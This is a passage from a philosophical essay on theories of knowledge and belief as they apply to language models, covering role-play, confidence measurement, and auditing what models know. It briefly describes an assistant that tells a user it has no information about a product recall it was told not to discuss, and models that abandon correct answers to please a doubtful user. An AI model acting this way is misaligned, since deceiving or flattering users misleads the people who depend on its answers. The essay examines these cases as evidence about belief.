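# Philosophical theories of knowledge attribution applied to language models

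## What does it mean to say that a language model knows something?

Knowledge attribution means saying that someone or something knows a thing, such as that a doctor knows which drugs interact. People now often attribute knowledge to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A user complains that a chatbot does not know about last week's election, or a safety researcher tries to find out whether a model knows how to culture a dangerous virus. Philosophers disagree about what would make such attributions true. The disagreement matters in practice because anyone who wants to write down what a model knows, or check whether it knows one particular thing, needs some idea of what counts as knowing.

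### How a language model works

A language model is an artificial neural network, a program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. It consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each of which has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds the products, applies a simple function and passes the result to the next layer. Large models have billions of weights, and their values distinguish a trained model from an untrained one of the same design.

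Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, divide training into two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network works through a huge body of text and code, often trillions of words, cut up into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point it computes a probability for every token that might come next, given the ones before:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

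After "To be or not to", a well-trained model gives the highest probability to "be". During training, a formula called the loss assigns each prediction a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. Nobody enters the capital of France into the network, so any information the network has about that fact is there because it helped with predicting text.

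When people use the model after training, its weights normally stay fixed. The program turns each input token into a long list of numbers, which the layers then change in turn. These values, called activations, last only while the model is processing that text. A mechanism called attention lets the numbers for earlier tokens affect those for later ones. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, trace how a model completes "Michael Jordan plays". Attention carries information about "Michael" forward to the position of "Jordan". Further layers combine the two names into a pattern for the basketball player and retrieve information associated with him from the weights. Attention then carries this information to the last position, where the network gives "basketball" a high probability.

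Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly but is of little use for conversation, because it may well follow a question with more questions. The second stage, post-training, turns it into an assistant. Developers train the model further on example exchanges, then adjust it towards the kind of response that human raters ranked higher for being helpful, honest and harmless. For the most advanced models, they add a stage that teaches the model to write out a chain of reasoning before it answers. Many products also place a hidden description of the assistant before the user's first message, and let the model search the web or consult stored notes.

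Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a language model knows nothing because it only predicts words. The inference fails because post-training optimises the network for things other than prediction, and because the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. Reproductive success, for example, explains why there are eyes without describing what an eye does. Rejecting the inference does not, however, show that models know anything.

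### Belief, knowledge and quasi-belief

A proposition is the true or false claim that a declarative sentence expresses. An English sentence and its French translation express the same proposition. A propositional attitude is a state directed at a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or doubting it. The attitude matters as much as the proposition. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that an AI system that believes lenders often refuse loans to some demographic group is very different to deal with from one that has that outcome as a goal.

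To believe a proposition is, roughly, to take it to be true. At any given moment, people hold most of their beliefs without using them. Someone asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France, for example. Philosophers call this a standing belief, in contrast to an occurrent judgement, which a person makes at a particular time. Chalmers suggests that a neural network would encode standing attitudes in its weights and occurrent ones in its activations. This is a good first approximation. But if a user mentions a nut allergy at the start of a long conversation, the model can still use that fact an hour later. The fact behaves rather like a standing belief, even though the weights have not changed.

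Knowing something takes more than believing it. The belief must be true, and even a true belief can fall short of knowledge, as when a gambler is convinced for no good reason that a certain horse will win and it does. Philosophers have long disagreed about what else is required. Most agree, however, that a person who knows something also believes it, so the first question is whether language models have beliefs.

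There are three main theories of belief. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, react and reason as someone who believes it would. Interpretationists hold that a system has a belief if the best overall explanation of its behaviour includes that belief. Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an internal state with that content that plays the right causal role. Suppose the model in the allergy case later leaves the almonds out of a recipe. An interpretationist could credit it with a belief about the allergy because that belief best explains the omission. A representationalist might agree, but would also look inside the model for a state with that content that helped produce the recipe. A dispositionalist would want to know what else the model is inclined to do, such as whether it would warn the same user about marzipan.

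All three theories concern know-that, which is knowing that a proposition is true. People also have know-how, such as knowing how to swim or tell a joke. Some philosophers think know-how is a kind of know-that, and others think it is separate. Much of what language models do well, such as translating or writing programs, looks like know-how. If know-how is separate, a list of the propositions a model knows would leave it out.

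Many people would object that only a thing with a mind can believe anything. Chalmers proposes a way around this objection in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). Congdon quotes the paper at length in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025). A system has a "quasi-belief" that something is so if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only stipulating the meaning of a new word. A person can therefore say that a model quasi-believes that Paris is the capital of France while leaving open whether it believes anything.

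Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have. A Roomba robot vacuum cleaner has quasi-beliefs about the shape of an apartment if it carries a map. Congdon thinks this standard is too low. ELIZA, a very simple 1960s chatbot, could count as quasi-desiring to learn more about its user, and terms that apply equally well to a Roomba, ELIZA and a current language model do not show what is special about the language model. Congdon argues that someone must eventually settle whether a quasi-belief is a belief.

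How much the difference between belief and quasi-belief matters depends on the purpose. A researcher who needs to know whether a model will supply a working recipe for a poison needs only the notion of quasi-belief, since the recipe is just as dangerous if the model has no mind. The difference matters more to someone who wants to count beliefs, because how behaviour can be interpreted depends on the scheme of interpretation, and two reasonable schemes may give different counts.

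### What does the knowing

We seldom doubt who the knower is when we say that a person knows something, but with a chatbot it could be the trained model itself, the character it presents, the single conversation, or the larger system that includes a search engine and stored notes.

Most people use "language model" to mean a design plus a set of weights. Chalmers denies that the model in this sense is what we talk to, for reasons that Beckmann and Butlin set out. It is an abstract object that need not be running anywhere, it does not change during a conversation, and when it runs, it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. The first two reasons seem weaker for knowledge, because standing beliefs are supposed to persist while nothing is happening, and unchanging weights on a disk could at least store them. The third reason is more serious,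 because the same weights can produce the speech of a physician in one context and of a man who thinks physicians are poisoning him in another.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model behind a chatbot as a simulator of characters. On this account, the simulator has no beliefs, though it can play characters who have them, and it does not settle on one character in advance. In a game of twenty questions, a person picks an object at the start and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot of this kind produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user regenerates the final reveal, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well.

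Suppose a model's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, and it has no access to news. Asked for the reigning champions, it names France, the 2018 winners. A person who said this would be stating a false belief in good faith. On the role-play account of Shanahan and colleagues, the model is playing a helpful, well-informed person from 2018, and the belief belongs to that character. They add that a user can distinguish such errors from invention by regenerating the answer many times. An answer based on wrong information encoded in the weights stays much the same, whereas made-up answers vary widely. So even on a theory that denies the model all beliefs, the weights contain information, some of it wrong, that an outsider can detect. Shanahan and colleagues limited their account to base models and warned that fine-tuning might blur the line between simulator and character.

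In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked for that line inside a post-trained model. They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, play fifteen characters from the past, including Darwin. For each character, they assembled 120 false statements that the character would have accepted, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They then used a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations, to measure how strongly the network represented each statement as true. On their scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

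After training on 300 answers in a character's voice, the model identified itself as that character 98% of the time, but the score that a truth probe gave the character's errors moved by only 0.05. When the researchers challenged the model with questions such as "Are you sure?", it maintained those errors in 14% of cases, often giving way while still speaking in character. It maintained truths that the character also accepted in 65% of cases. A heavier method, which trains a written account of the character's outlook into the weights, moved the score by 0.12, and the model then defended the errors 62% of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues concede that the probe may respond to something like plausibility instead of truth. Subject to that caveat, light role-play seems to leave the network's internal sorting of true from false mostly unchanged, so the character's statements do not fully reveal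 what the model represents internally. Heavier training begins to change that sorting, so the distinction between the model and the character it plays is a matter of degree.

Conversation can have a stronger effect on some topics. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes replaying prepared conversations to a model, one about consciousness and one about chakras in which the model's lines contain unusual claims. For generic questions, the model's internal marking of answers as factual or non-factual stayed roughly the same. For questions about the topic of the conversation, it reversed, so that factual answers were marked as non-factual. Knowledge of ordinary facts therefore seems to be a property of the weights that persists across most roles. But for the subject under discussion, it may be impossible to say what the model takes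 to be true without specifying the conversation.

Some philosophers therefore attribute the beliefs to the character. Beckmann and Butlin point to evidence that the default assistant is more than a passing role. In one experiment they describe, researchers had three open models play 275 roles, from "analyst" to "ghost", and recorded the average activations for each. The roles differed mainly along one dimension, from assistant-like characters to fantastical ones, and this dimension was nearly the same in all three models. Post-training appears to place a model at the assistant-like end, which gives the assistant a stability that the role-play account of base models did not cover.

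Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, locate the mind of the character a language model plays in the exchange between user and model. They compare it with a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which two players voice a queen and a bard. An onlooker could predict a good deal by attributing beliefs to the queen and the bard, but attributing them to the players works better, so the game contains two minds, not four. They argue that a chat with a language model has no better alternative of this kind, and that the character is the simplest thing to attribute beliefs to. They assume interpretationism without defending it. They are arguing against the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who regards the lasting conversation partner as an illusion. Ten turns of a conversation may be processed in ten different data centres, and in Birch's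 view only the written record connects them.

If the conversation is the subject that knows, it matters what counts as a single conversation. Chalmers favours what he calls a thread, a series of processing steps that each receive the record of the earlier ones. A thread continues even if the company switches to a different model midway. Beckmann and Butlin object that a switch destroys more than Chalmers allows, because attention within one model passes on far more than the words. When Claude was asked for a line to rhyme with "grab it", it activated a pattern for "rabbit" before it had written the first word of that line. A different model taking over mid-line would receive the words already written but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit". They conclude that such a conversation contains two minds in succession. What the user said earlier survives the switch because it is in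 the record, but anything the first model had in its weights and never mentioned does not. A chatbot may therefore know something before the switch and not after it, with no sign of the change on the screen.

The widest candidate for the knower is the whole system, including its search tool and files. The standard example comes from "The Extended Mind", a 1998 paper by Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries, so he looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she searched her memory, because the entry plays the same role for him as the memory does for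 her. Their argument depends on the notebook being always at hand, easy to consult and automatically trusted. They also suggest that Otto must have accepted the entry when he wrote it, though they were less sure that this condition was necessary. Critics reply that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook.

A file of notes that an assistant writes for itself, and that the software loads at the start of each session, is fairly similar to Otto's notebook. Web search is not, because the model has never accepted most of what is online, and a well-designed assistant should not trust a page just because it appeared in a search. So even for someone convinced by the Otto example, a model with a search engine knows what is in its notes and can find out the rest. This distinction may matter little to someone worried about misuse, who would consider a dangerous fact that the system can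 look up in two seconds about as bad as one stored in its weights.

### Inventory and audit

A person might want an inventory of a model's knowledge, which is a list meant to contain everything the model knows. They might also want an audit, which checks whether the model knows a specified thing, or anything in a specified area, without a complete list. The three theories of belief, and the different candidates for what does the knowing, do not all allow both.

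A library catalogue is an inventory, and it works because of several facts about libraries. Books are separate items, so one record can stand for one book. The library either owns a given book or does not. The records are finite, and the other facts about the collection follow from them. For example, a reader can count the books on beekeeping from the records, so the cataloguer does not need to record the total. Finally, the cataloguer can find all the books by walking along the shelves to the end.

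It may not be possible to list what a language model knows. Training might spread a single fact across weights that also serve thousands of other facts, leaving no separate items to record. Whether a model believes something might depend on how a question is worded or which role the model is playing, with no answer independent of the wording and role. A complete list might also have no end, since anyone who believes that Paris is the capital of France presumably also believes that Lyon is not, and likewise for every other city. A list could therefore hold only a base from which the rest follows. Philosophers call what is stored as such explicit knowledge, and what the system could derive from it implicit knowledge. Even if a finite base exists, there might be no known method for finding it.

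Asking a librarian is more like an audit. Suppose a reader asks whether the library has anything on the draining of the Fens, and the librarian, who has worked there for thirty years, says that it has two books and that one is out on loan. Her answer is useful only if it is reliable, and the reader can test her reliability by asking about a few books he has already looked for on the shelves. He doesn't need to know whether her knowledge of the collection divides into separate items, or how to write it all down.

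A person can show what she knows by answering a question only if she understands it and is willing to answer. The corresponding problem with language models is elicitation, which covers any procedure for getting a model to show what it knows or can do. When a model fails to answer, it may not know the answer, but the question may also have been badly worded, or the model may be playing a role that calls for ignorance or have been trained to refuse.

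An inventory or audit of what a language model knows must specify whether the knower is the model's weights, the model in a particular conversation, or a system that includes web search. An inventory of the weights would apply to every user of that version of the model. An inventory of a conversation would be out of date after the next message, and an inventory of everything a system with web search can reach would have to include much of the web. An audit works better for the broader cases because access to more sources doesn't make a system harder to question, just as a librarian who can order books from other libraries is no harder to question than one who cannot.

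An audit covers only what the auditors ask about, so it cannot reveal attitudes they didn't think to look for. Much of the appeal of projects such as what Chalmers calls thought logging, a running record of an AI system's relevant attitudes, is that they may reveal these. Similarly, a reader browsing a library catalogue may find a book he would never have thought to request at the desk.

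## Does a model know whatever it is disposed to say and act on?

Dispositionalism makes belief depend on what a model would do in various situations. Questioning the model creates such situations, so the theory is convenient for someone who can question the model but cannot look inside it. It is hard to decide which behaviour counts and which situations give the model a fair chance to show it.

### The stereotype of a believer

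The theory owes much to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle describes someone who believes the ice is dangerously thin. This person says so, objects when others deny it and draws conclusions from it, and also skates warily, shudders, imagines disasters and warns other skaters. For Ryle, having the belief consists in being prone to do all this.

*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) builds a more detailed theory on Ryle's remarks. A disposition is a tendency to do something when a certain condition holds. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water even if it never gets wet, and a sleeping person can likewise have a belief without acting on it. Schwitzgebel's main example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. The dispositions that go with it can be behavioural (offering a beer to a thirsty guest), cognitive (concluding that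 there is beer in the house) or experiential (feeling surprised on finding none).

Schwitzgebel calls the cluster of dispositions associated with a belief its stereotype. A person has the belief if they match the stereotype closely enough in the respects that matter for the purpose at hand. No single disposition is essential, just as having four legs isn't essential to being a tiger. He compares beliefs to personality traits. In his view, being hot-tempered is just having tendencies such as getting angry at small provocations and being slow to cool off.

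How people act on a belief also depends on their other beliefs and desires. A man who believes that his aunt's train arrives in twenty-five minutes will go to the station only if he wants to meet her. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm used cases like this against attempts to define beliefs purely in terms of behaviour. Schwitzgebel wants to say when it is right to attribute a particular belief to someone, and he is willing to mention their other beliefs and desires rather than define the belief by behaviour alone.

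### In-between belief

In Schwitzgebel's example, Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it to her husband and deplores a friend's parenting because the friend's daughter uses drugs. Yet she is afraid and suspicious when her son comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes. According to Schwitzgebel, someone could know everything about Geraldine and still be unable to say simply that she believes he smokes or that she doesn't, because she is in between. This is different from being unsure, because she is confident of one thing in some situations and of the opposite in others.

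Forgetting produces in-between cases too. Schwitzgebel could once recite his old telephone number in Berkeley. Later he needed a prompt, and he expected that eventually he would only be able to pick it out from a list. A model that chooses the right date from four options but gives a wrong one when asked an open question is a similar case.

*The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (Schwitzgebel, 2022) applies this to tests of what children know. Psychologists who think children acquire a piece of knowledge early tend to reject the harder tests as too demanding, while those who think it comes late tend to reject the easier ones as too lenient. If knowledge comes gradually, equally good tests should often give different results, and the same would hold for tests of what a language model knows.

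### Does experience matter?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, call a dispositional theory narrow if it leaves out experience and wide if it includes experience. Robert Stalnaker's narrow theory holds that people believe something if they tend to act in ways that would get them what they want if that belief and their others were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some AI systems already have beliefs on narrow theories. Their main example is a set of characters in a simulated town, each of which combines a language model with a file of memories and goals. One character's goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like, and their replies shaped the plans.

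Stalnaker's definition is harder to apply to a chatbot with no such file, because it is less clear what the chatbot wants. If it aims to give accurate answers, naming France as the reigning football champions shows a belief about football, but if it aims to play a character from 2018, the same answer may show only a belief about what that character would say.

Schwitzgebel's own theory is wide, counting experiences as well as behaviour, so a system with no experiences could at best be an in-between case of belief. He defends this in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* by asking why we care what people believe. Someone who wonders whether a friend finds plaid dungarees hideous wants to know what the friend is quietly thinking, as well as what she will say and buy. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that if aliens arrived, we could plausibly know they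 had beliefs while still being unsure whether they were conscious. Schwitzgebel does not strongly object to counting behaviour alone for practical reasons.

On the narrow version, enough questioning could settle what a model knows, but on the wide version it could not, because people disagree about which systems have experiences. Schwitzgebel expects that disagreement to last a long time.

### Belief with an asterisk

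Schwitzgebel therefore introduces "belief*", which is belief without any commitment to experience. He suggests that a language model might believe* a proposition if:

- it consistently states the proposition, or something similar, when someone asks about it directly;
- it frequently does so when the proposition is relevant to something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies the proposition or what plainly follows from it, and rarely claims ignorance;
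- it commonly draws conclusions from the proposition and its other beliefs* when they matter to what it is about to write;
- these tendencies are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against the proposition.

Belief* is much harder to have than Chalmers's quasi-belief. ELIZA, for example, would fail these conditions because it did not draw conclusions from facts.

Schwitzgebel judged that the models of early 2025 did not generally meet the conditions. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes the reverse. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and correctly concluded that the answer was cobalt. These are anecdotes about old models, and he adds that even those models were very stable on common knowledge such as the capital of France.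 Still, the examples show why one model can believe* some things and not others. He draws no sharp line between a model's beliefs* and what he calls "wobbly responding", and recommends attributing a belief* when the match is good enough for the purpose.

He expects people to find the asterisk too much trouble. If a care robot rolls straight to the drawer with the pills, its users will say it knows where the pills are, and eventually this use may become the literal meaning of "know".

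Krzysztof Posłajko holds that the ordinary concept of belief requires stored internal states that cause behaviour, which might seem to conflict with Schwitzgebel's dispositional theory. If there are no such states, Posłajko thinks the concept is misleading and needs revising, although it can still be useful and true to say that people believe things. Schwitzgebel replies that the ordinary concept contains conflicting elements, and that his theory is one acceptable way of making it precise. People do say that someone acted "because" of a belief, but they also say that a glass broke because it was fragile, and fragility is a disposition. He adds that Posłajko should welcome belief*, since someone who thinks no deeper fact determines our usage has little reason to resist a useful extension of it.

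### Masked dispositions and fair conditions

A model's answer can change with the wording of the question, the language, the role it is playing and pressure from the user. In the role-play experiment by Sturgeon and colleagues, the lightly trained model, when challenged, stood by truths far more often than by its character's errors, but it still failed to maintain about a third of the truths. A question such as "Are you sure?" is not evidence that a statement is false, so on Schwitzgebel's last condition these failures count against the model's believing* those truths, unless it has an excuse.

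People often have an excuse for not saying or acting on what they believe. Joe believes that there is beer in his fridge, but he is stingy and does not offer any to his guest. He would also keep quiet if speaking would set off a bomb. Philosophers say that a disposition is masked when something stops it from showing without removing it. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it will survive a fall. Schwitzgebel accordingly holds that the dispositions in a belief's stereotype show only if other things are equal, and that an excused failure to show them does not count against having the belief.

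Schwitzgebel considers the idea that a failure to act like a believer is excused, rather than a sign that the belief is missing, if it is confined to particular circumstances. Joe, for example, would behave like a believer again if the gunman left or the guest stopped asking for beer. Schwitzgebel decides that this adds little, because it only spells out what "other things being equal" already means, and that no explicit rule can replace practised judgement. The idea is still useful in practice. Suppose a company instructs its assistant not to discuss a product recall, and the assistant tells a user that it has no information about one. If it also steers users towards other products and corrects a mistyped batch number, the instruction is probably masking what it knows. If it recommends the recalled product, it more likely does not know about the recall.

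Some of the variation in a model's answers is easy to excuse on this basis. Schwitzgebel mentions an actor preparing for a part as a case of masking, and if a model has been told to play a Victorian physician, its outdated answers about fevers can be excused in much the same way. Misunderstanding a question also excuses a wrong answer, but only if the wording was confusing. A leading question can make a model appear to know more than it does, because the model may only be disposed to agree with whatever the user suggests.

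Contradictions between languages are less straightforward. In Saul Kripke's example, Pierre says in English that London is ugly and denies it in French, because he does not realise that "London" and "Londres" name the same city. Schwitzgebel treats this as an in-between case that results from ignorance of a related fact. That ignorance cannot explain the same contradiction in a model that correctly translates "Londres" as "London", so the model's failure seems worse than Pierre's.

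The hardest case is a model that abandons its answer under pressure. Training on human raters' preferences may have made it inclined to please, and a contrary desire is one of the standard excuses for not acting on a belief. But a person who drops an opinion whenever anyone looks doubtful does not hold it very firmly. An observer would want to know whether the model returns to its first answer when the subject comes up again and keeps relying on that answer in other work.

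Whether a test of a model's knowledge is fair also depends on why someone is asking. Schwitzgebel imagines a child who has learned that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but is unsure whether the Pilgrims were refugees, warriors or Native Americans. We might say she believes that the Pilgrims landed there in 1620 if we want to know how she will do in a quiz on dates, but hesitate to say so in a conversation about history. Similarly, a user who relies on a model for medical advice needs to know how it answers ordinary questions. A researcher worried about misuse should also count answers that appear only after hours of persistent prompting, because a determined person could get them the same way.

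### Measuring confidence

Belief comes in degrees of confidence, which philosophers call credences. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) examine three ways researchers try to measure a model's credence in a proposition, using the example that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*. They take a credence to be a real mental state that helps explain behaviour, and they think it plausible but unproven that models have credences.

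The simplest way to test for a credence is to ask the model how confident it is. But a model samples each token from a probability distribution, so it might report 75% one time and 90% another. Even if it has a credence, chance determines whether a given report matches it.

Researchers can instead ask who directed the film a hundred times. If the model names Fincher 95 times, they infer a credence of about 95%. Keeling and Street object that the result depends on settings that the user chooses. One of these is the temperature, T, which controls how evenly the lottery spreads its chances. The network gives each token k a score xₖ, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

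pₖ = exp(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ/T)

Suppose a model can answer only "True", with a score of 2, or "False", with a score of 0. The probability of "True" is about 88% at a temperature of 1, 98% at 0.5, and 73% at 2. The model's weights are the same at every temperature, so it would be odd if its confidence changed. One could reply that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is the right one for measuring confidence.

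Top-p sampling raises the same problem. The program draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold p. With a threshold of 0.8 and a temperature of 1, "True" would be the only token in that set, and the model would give that answer every time. Keeling and Street suggest setting p to 1, which keeps every token available. Even then, they say, nobody has explained how the spread of answers would reliably reflect a credence. Shanahan and colleagues proposed using repeated answers to tell wrong information from invention. The objection also applies to their proposal, because a low threshold can make an invented answer look stable.

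The third method uses no lottery. The prompt states a proposition and asks whether it is true or false, and the method measures the probability that the model gives to "True". But that is the probability of a token, not of the proposition to which a credence would apply. A model can also agree by writing "Yes" or "Correct", and it is unclear how the probability of any one of these words relates to confidence in the proposition.

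Temperature is easier for a dispositionalist to explain, because it is one of the conditions under which the system operates. A product that runs at a fixed temperature can therefore have different dispositions from the same weights at another setting. But sampling can still mislead. If a model always says yes in English and no in French, an equal mixture of the two suggests a credence of 50%, although the model never shows any uncertainty. It resembles Geraldine more than someone waiting for a coin toss. A model that was really uncertain might hedge or look something up, just as a less confident Joe, in Schwitzgebel's example, offers to check whether he has any beer.

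### Do dispositions explain anything?

The representationalists Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum object that the dispositional account describes belief without explaining it. They point to card-sorting experiments in which people told to pick out the spades and clubs are faster and make fewer mistakes than people told to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, although these are the same cards. A representationalist can say that the second group has a more complicated representation of the task, because it contains negations that take time to process. A dispositionalist can say that the second group is disposed to be slower, but that is what needs explaining. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would also say that Geraldine has two contradictory beliefs, stored separately and called up by different situations.

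Schwitzgebel replies that explanatory depth is a virtue only when it is available. Something inside people explains extraverted behaviour, but nobody would conclude that extraverts must have an internal switch set to "E", and psychologists can study extraversion without defining it as its internal cause. Saying that Geraldine believes both things doesn't help until someone describes how she acts in different situations, and the dispositional account consists of that description.

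Dispositionalists and representationalists could partly agree, since stored representations might turn out to produce the dispositions. But Schwitzgebel argues in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022) that if representationalists count any system with the right dispositions as storing the representation, they are dispositionalists using misleading language. If they instead require a specific internal design, they are guessing that science will find that design, and he suspects it won't. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), he adds that representationalists cannot say which of many nearly identical contents a person has stored.

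In *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), Schwitzgebel promises to abandon his view on the day scientists can point to the structure someone has if they believe their daughter is at school. Such a structure may be easier to find in language models than in brains, because researchers can record every activation and change any weight. But a structure found in one model might be missing from another, and Schwitzgebel thinks a general theory of belief should not depend on such details.

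### Saying and doing

Jan Broersen (2025) argues in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots* that chatbots, unlike Ryle's skater on thin ice, only talk. A chatbot can recite even the obscure rules of chess perfectly and play fairly well, then suddenly make an illegal move. Broersen thinks it recites from patterns in texts about the rules and plays from patterns in records of games, with nothing connecting the two. He thinks more training will hide this disconnect without removing it.

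Broersen supports the claim with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on texts that state the rules of chess wrongly but describe games with only legal moves. The model would play correctly while reciting false rules. Broersen concludes that what a model says it knows is never the basis for what it does. This does not follow. A teacher could get a child to recite false rules while playing by the true ones, but that would not show that other children ignore the rules they recite. Similarly, training can keep the two abilities separate, but ordinary training may still connect them.

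The evidence from actual chatbots is anecdotal, and models that write out their reasoning complicate it. Such a model can state a rule and then check a proposed move against it, so the stated rule becomes part of the text that determines the move. Broersen admits in a footnote that instructions in a hidden prompt affect behaviour, although he thinks they create further disconnects.

People also fail to act on what they know. Broersen answers that a person caught doing this will give reasons or change something until their words and actions agree again, whereas a chatbot apologises because of its training and may repeat the mistake. He grants that this will not persuade anyone who cares only about behaviour. A dispositionalist would treat a chatbot that recites the rules of chess and breaks them as an in-between case, and would be satisfied once its play reliably matched its words, including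 in unfamiliar situations. A tester could announce that in today's game bishops may also move one square sideways, and see whether the model's play changes.

### Sampling a profile

On this theory, a tester can investigate a belief by sampling the dispositions that make it up. They might ask directly about cobalt's place in the periodic table, set a chemistry problem that depends on it, ask again in Portuguese and then express doubt about the answer. The sample will never be complete because, Schwitzgebel says, these dispositions are not a finite set that anyone could specify, and people recognise new ones as they go along. For example, someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous would normally refuse to wear them, but might put them on to repel an unwanted suitor.

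It is also unclear what an inventory should list. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge may also believe that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge and that there is beer in the kitchen, and much the same behaviour shows all three beliefs. Schwitzgebel regards attempts to count stored beliefs as a pseudo-puzzle, and the dispositions do not settle whether to list one entry or three. Each entry would also need more than a yes or no. The entry for cobalt would have to record how often the model gets it right, in which languages, and whether it still does after the user says "Are you sure?"

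## Does a model know whatever best explains its behaviour?

Interpretationists hold that the best explanation of a system's behaviour determines what the system believes, and that this explanation has to cover beliefs, desires and the meanings of words together. For example, when a model drops a correct answer because a user seems doubtful, nobody can settle what it believes without also deciding whether it wants to please.

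### Interpreting a stranger

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language, a task he called radical interpretation. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the speaker says "Es regnet". Davidson lets the interpreter assume that the speaker takes this sentence to be true. The speaker does so because of both what the sentence means and what he believes. If the interpreter knew either, she could work out the other, but she knows neither.

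Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is rational and has beliefs much like her own. If he says "Es regnet" when it is raining, she assumes he believes it is raining and guesses that this is what the sentence means. She then tests the guess in other weather and on other sentences that contain "regnet". Because each word appears in many sentences, she is testing a theory of the whole language, and a change in one place forces changes elsewhere. Philosophers call this holism. She can still attribute a false belief to the speaker when it makes better sense of what he does.

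Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, poses a larger problem, in which we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the state of every particle in his body, his history and what he would do in other circumstances. From these facts we have to work out what he believes and desires and what his sentences mean. Nobody could do this in practice, but Lewis is asking what makes it true that Karl believes something, not how anyone could find out.

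Chalmers points out that Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to go on, whereas Lewis's evidence includes what goes on inside Karl. Someone who can only chat with a language model is in much the same position as Davidson's interpreter. A company that has the model's weights and can record its activations is closer to the position Lewis describes. Chalmers thinks Lewis's imaginary task becomes fairly realistic for AI systems, because researchers can know almost everything about the computation.

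Physical facts reveal beliefs only with the help of principles that connect the two. Lewis proposes six and takes them all from common sense, because he thinks that bringing in specialised scientific findings would change the subject:

- Charity: Karl believes and wants what he ought to, by our lights, given his evidence and training.
- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
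- Truthfulness: he wants to avoid saying things that are not true, and expects the same of the people he talks to.
- Generativity: the meanings of his sentences follow from a finite and fairly simple set of rules.
- Manifestation: what he can be brought to say normally shows what he believes, unless he has a reason for deception or secrecy.
- Triangle: he has the same beliefs whether we state them in his language or in ours.

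Lewis's version of charity allows for understandable mistakes. If we would have made an error with the evidence available to Karl, the person being interpreted, we should attribute that error to him. By this standard, if a model's training ended before the 2022 World Cup, we should interpret it as believing that France are the reigning champions.

Lewis complains that Davidson's method relies too heavily on speech and too little on other behaviour. This is awkward for anyone interpreting a chatbot, since text is nearly all it produces. If a model also books flights or edits files, the interpreter can use those actions as evidence too.

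### The intentional stance

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Daniel Dennett's three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, a person uses the laws of nature, for example to predict that a pot on a burner will boil. From the design stance, she assumes that a thing will do what its maker designed it to do, so she expects an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, she treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. Someone playing a chess computer can predict in this way that it will rescue its queen. For Dennett, being a believer consists in behaving in ways that the intentional stance usefully predicts.

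Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, holds that the patterns in behaviour are real and that talk of beliefs is a way of describing them, though this may make beliefs sound like a convenient fiction. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity is not one of its pieces, yet its position determines whether the chair will tip over. Some critics of the comparison thought centres of gravity were obviously fictions, and others thought they were obviously real. If Dennett is right, a model could have a belief even if researchers searched its weights and found no separate item for it.

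### Names that a model invents

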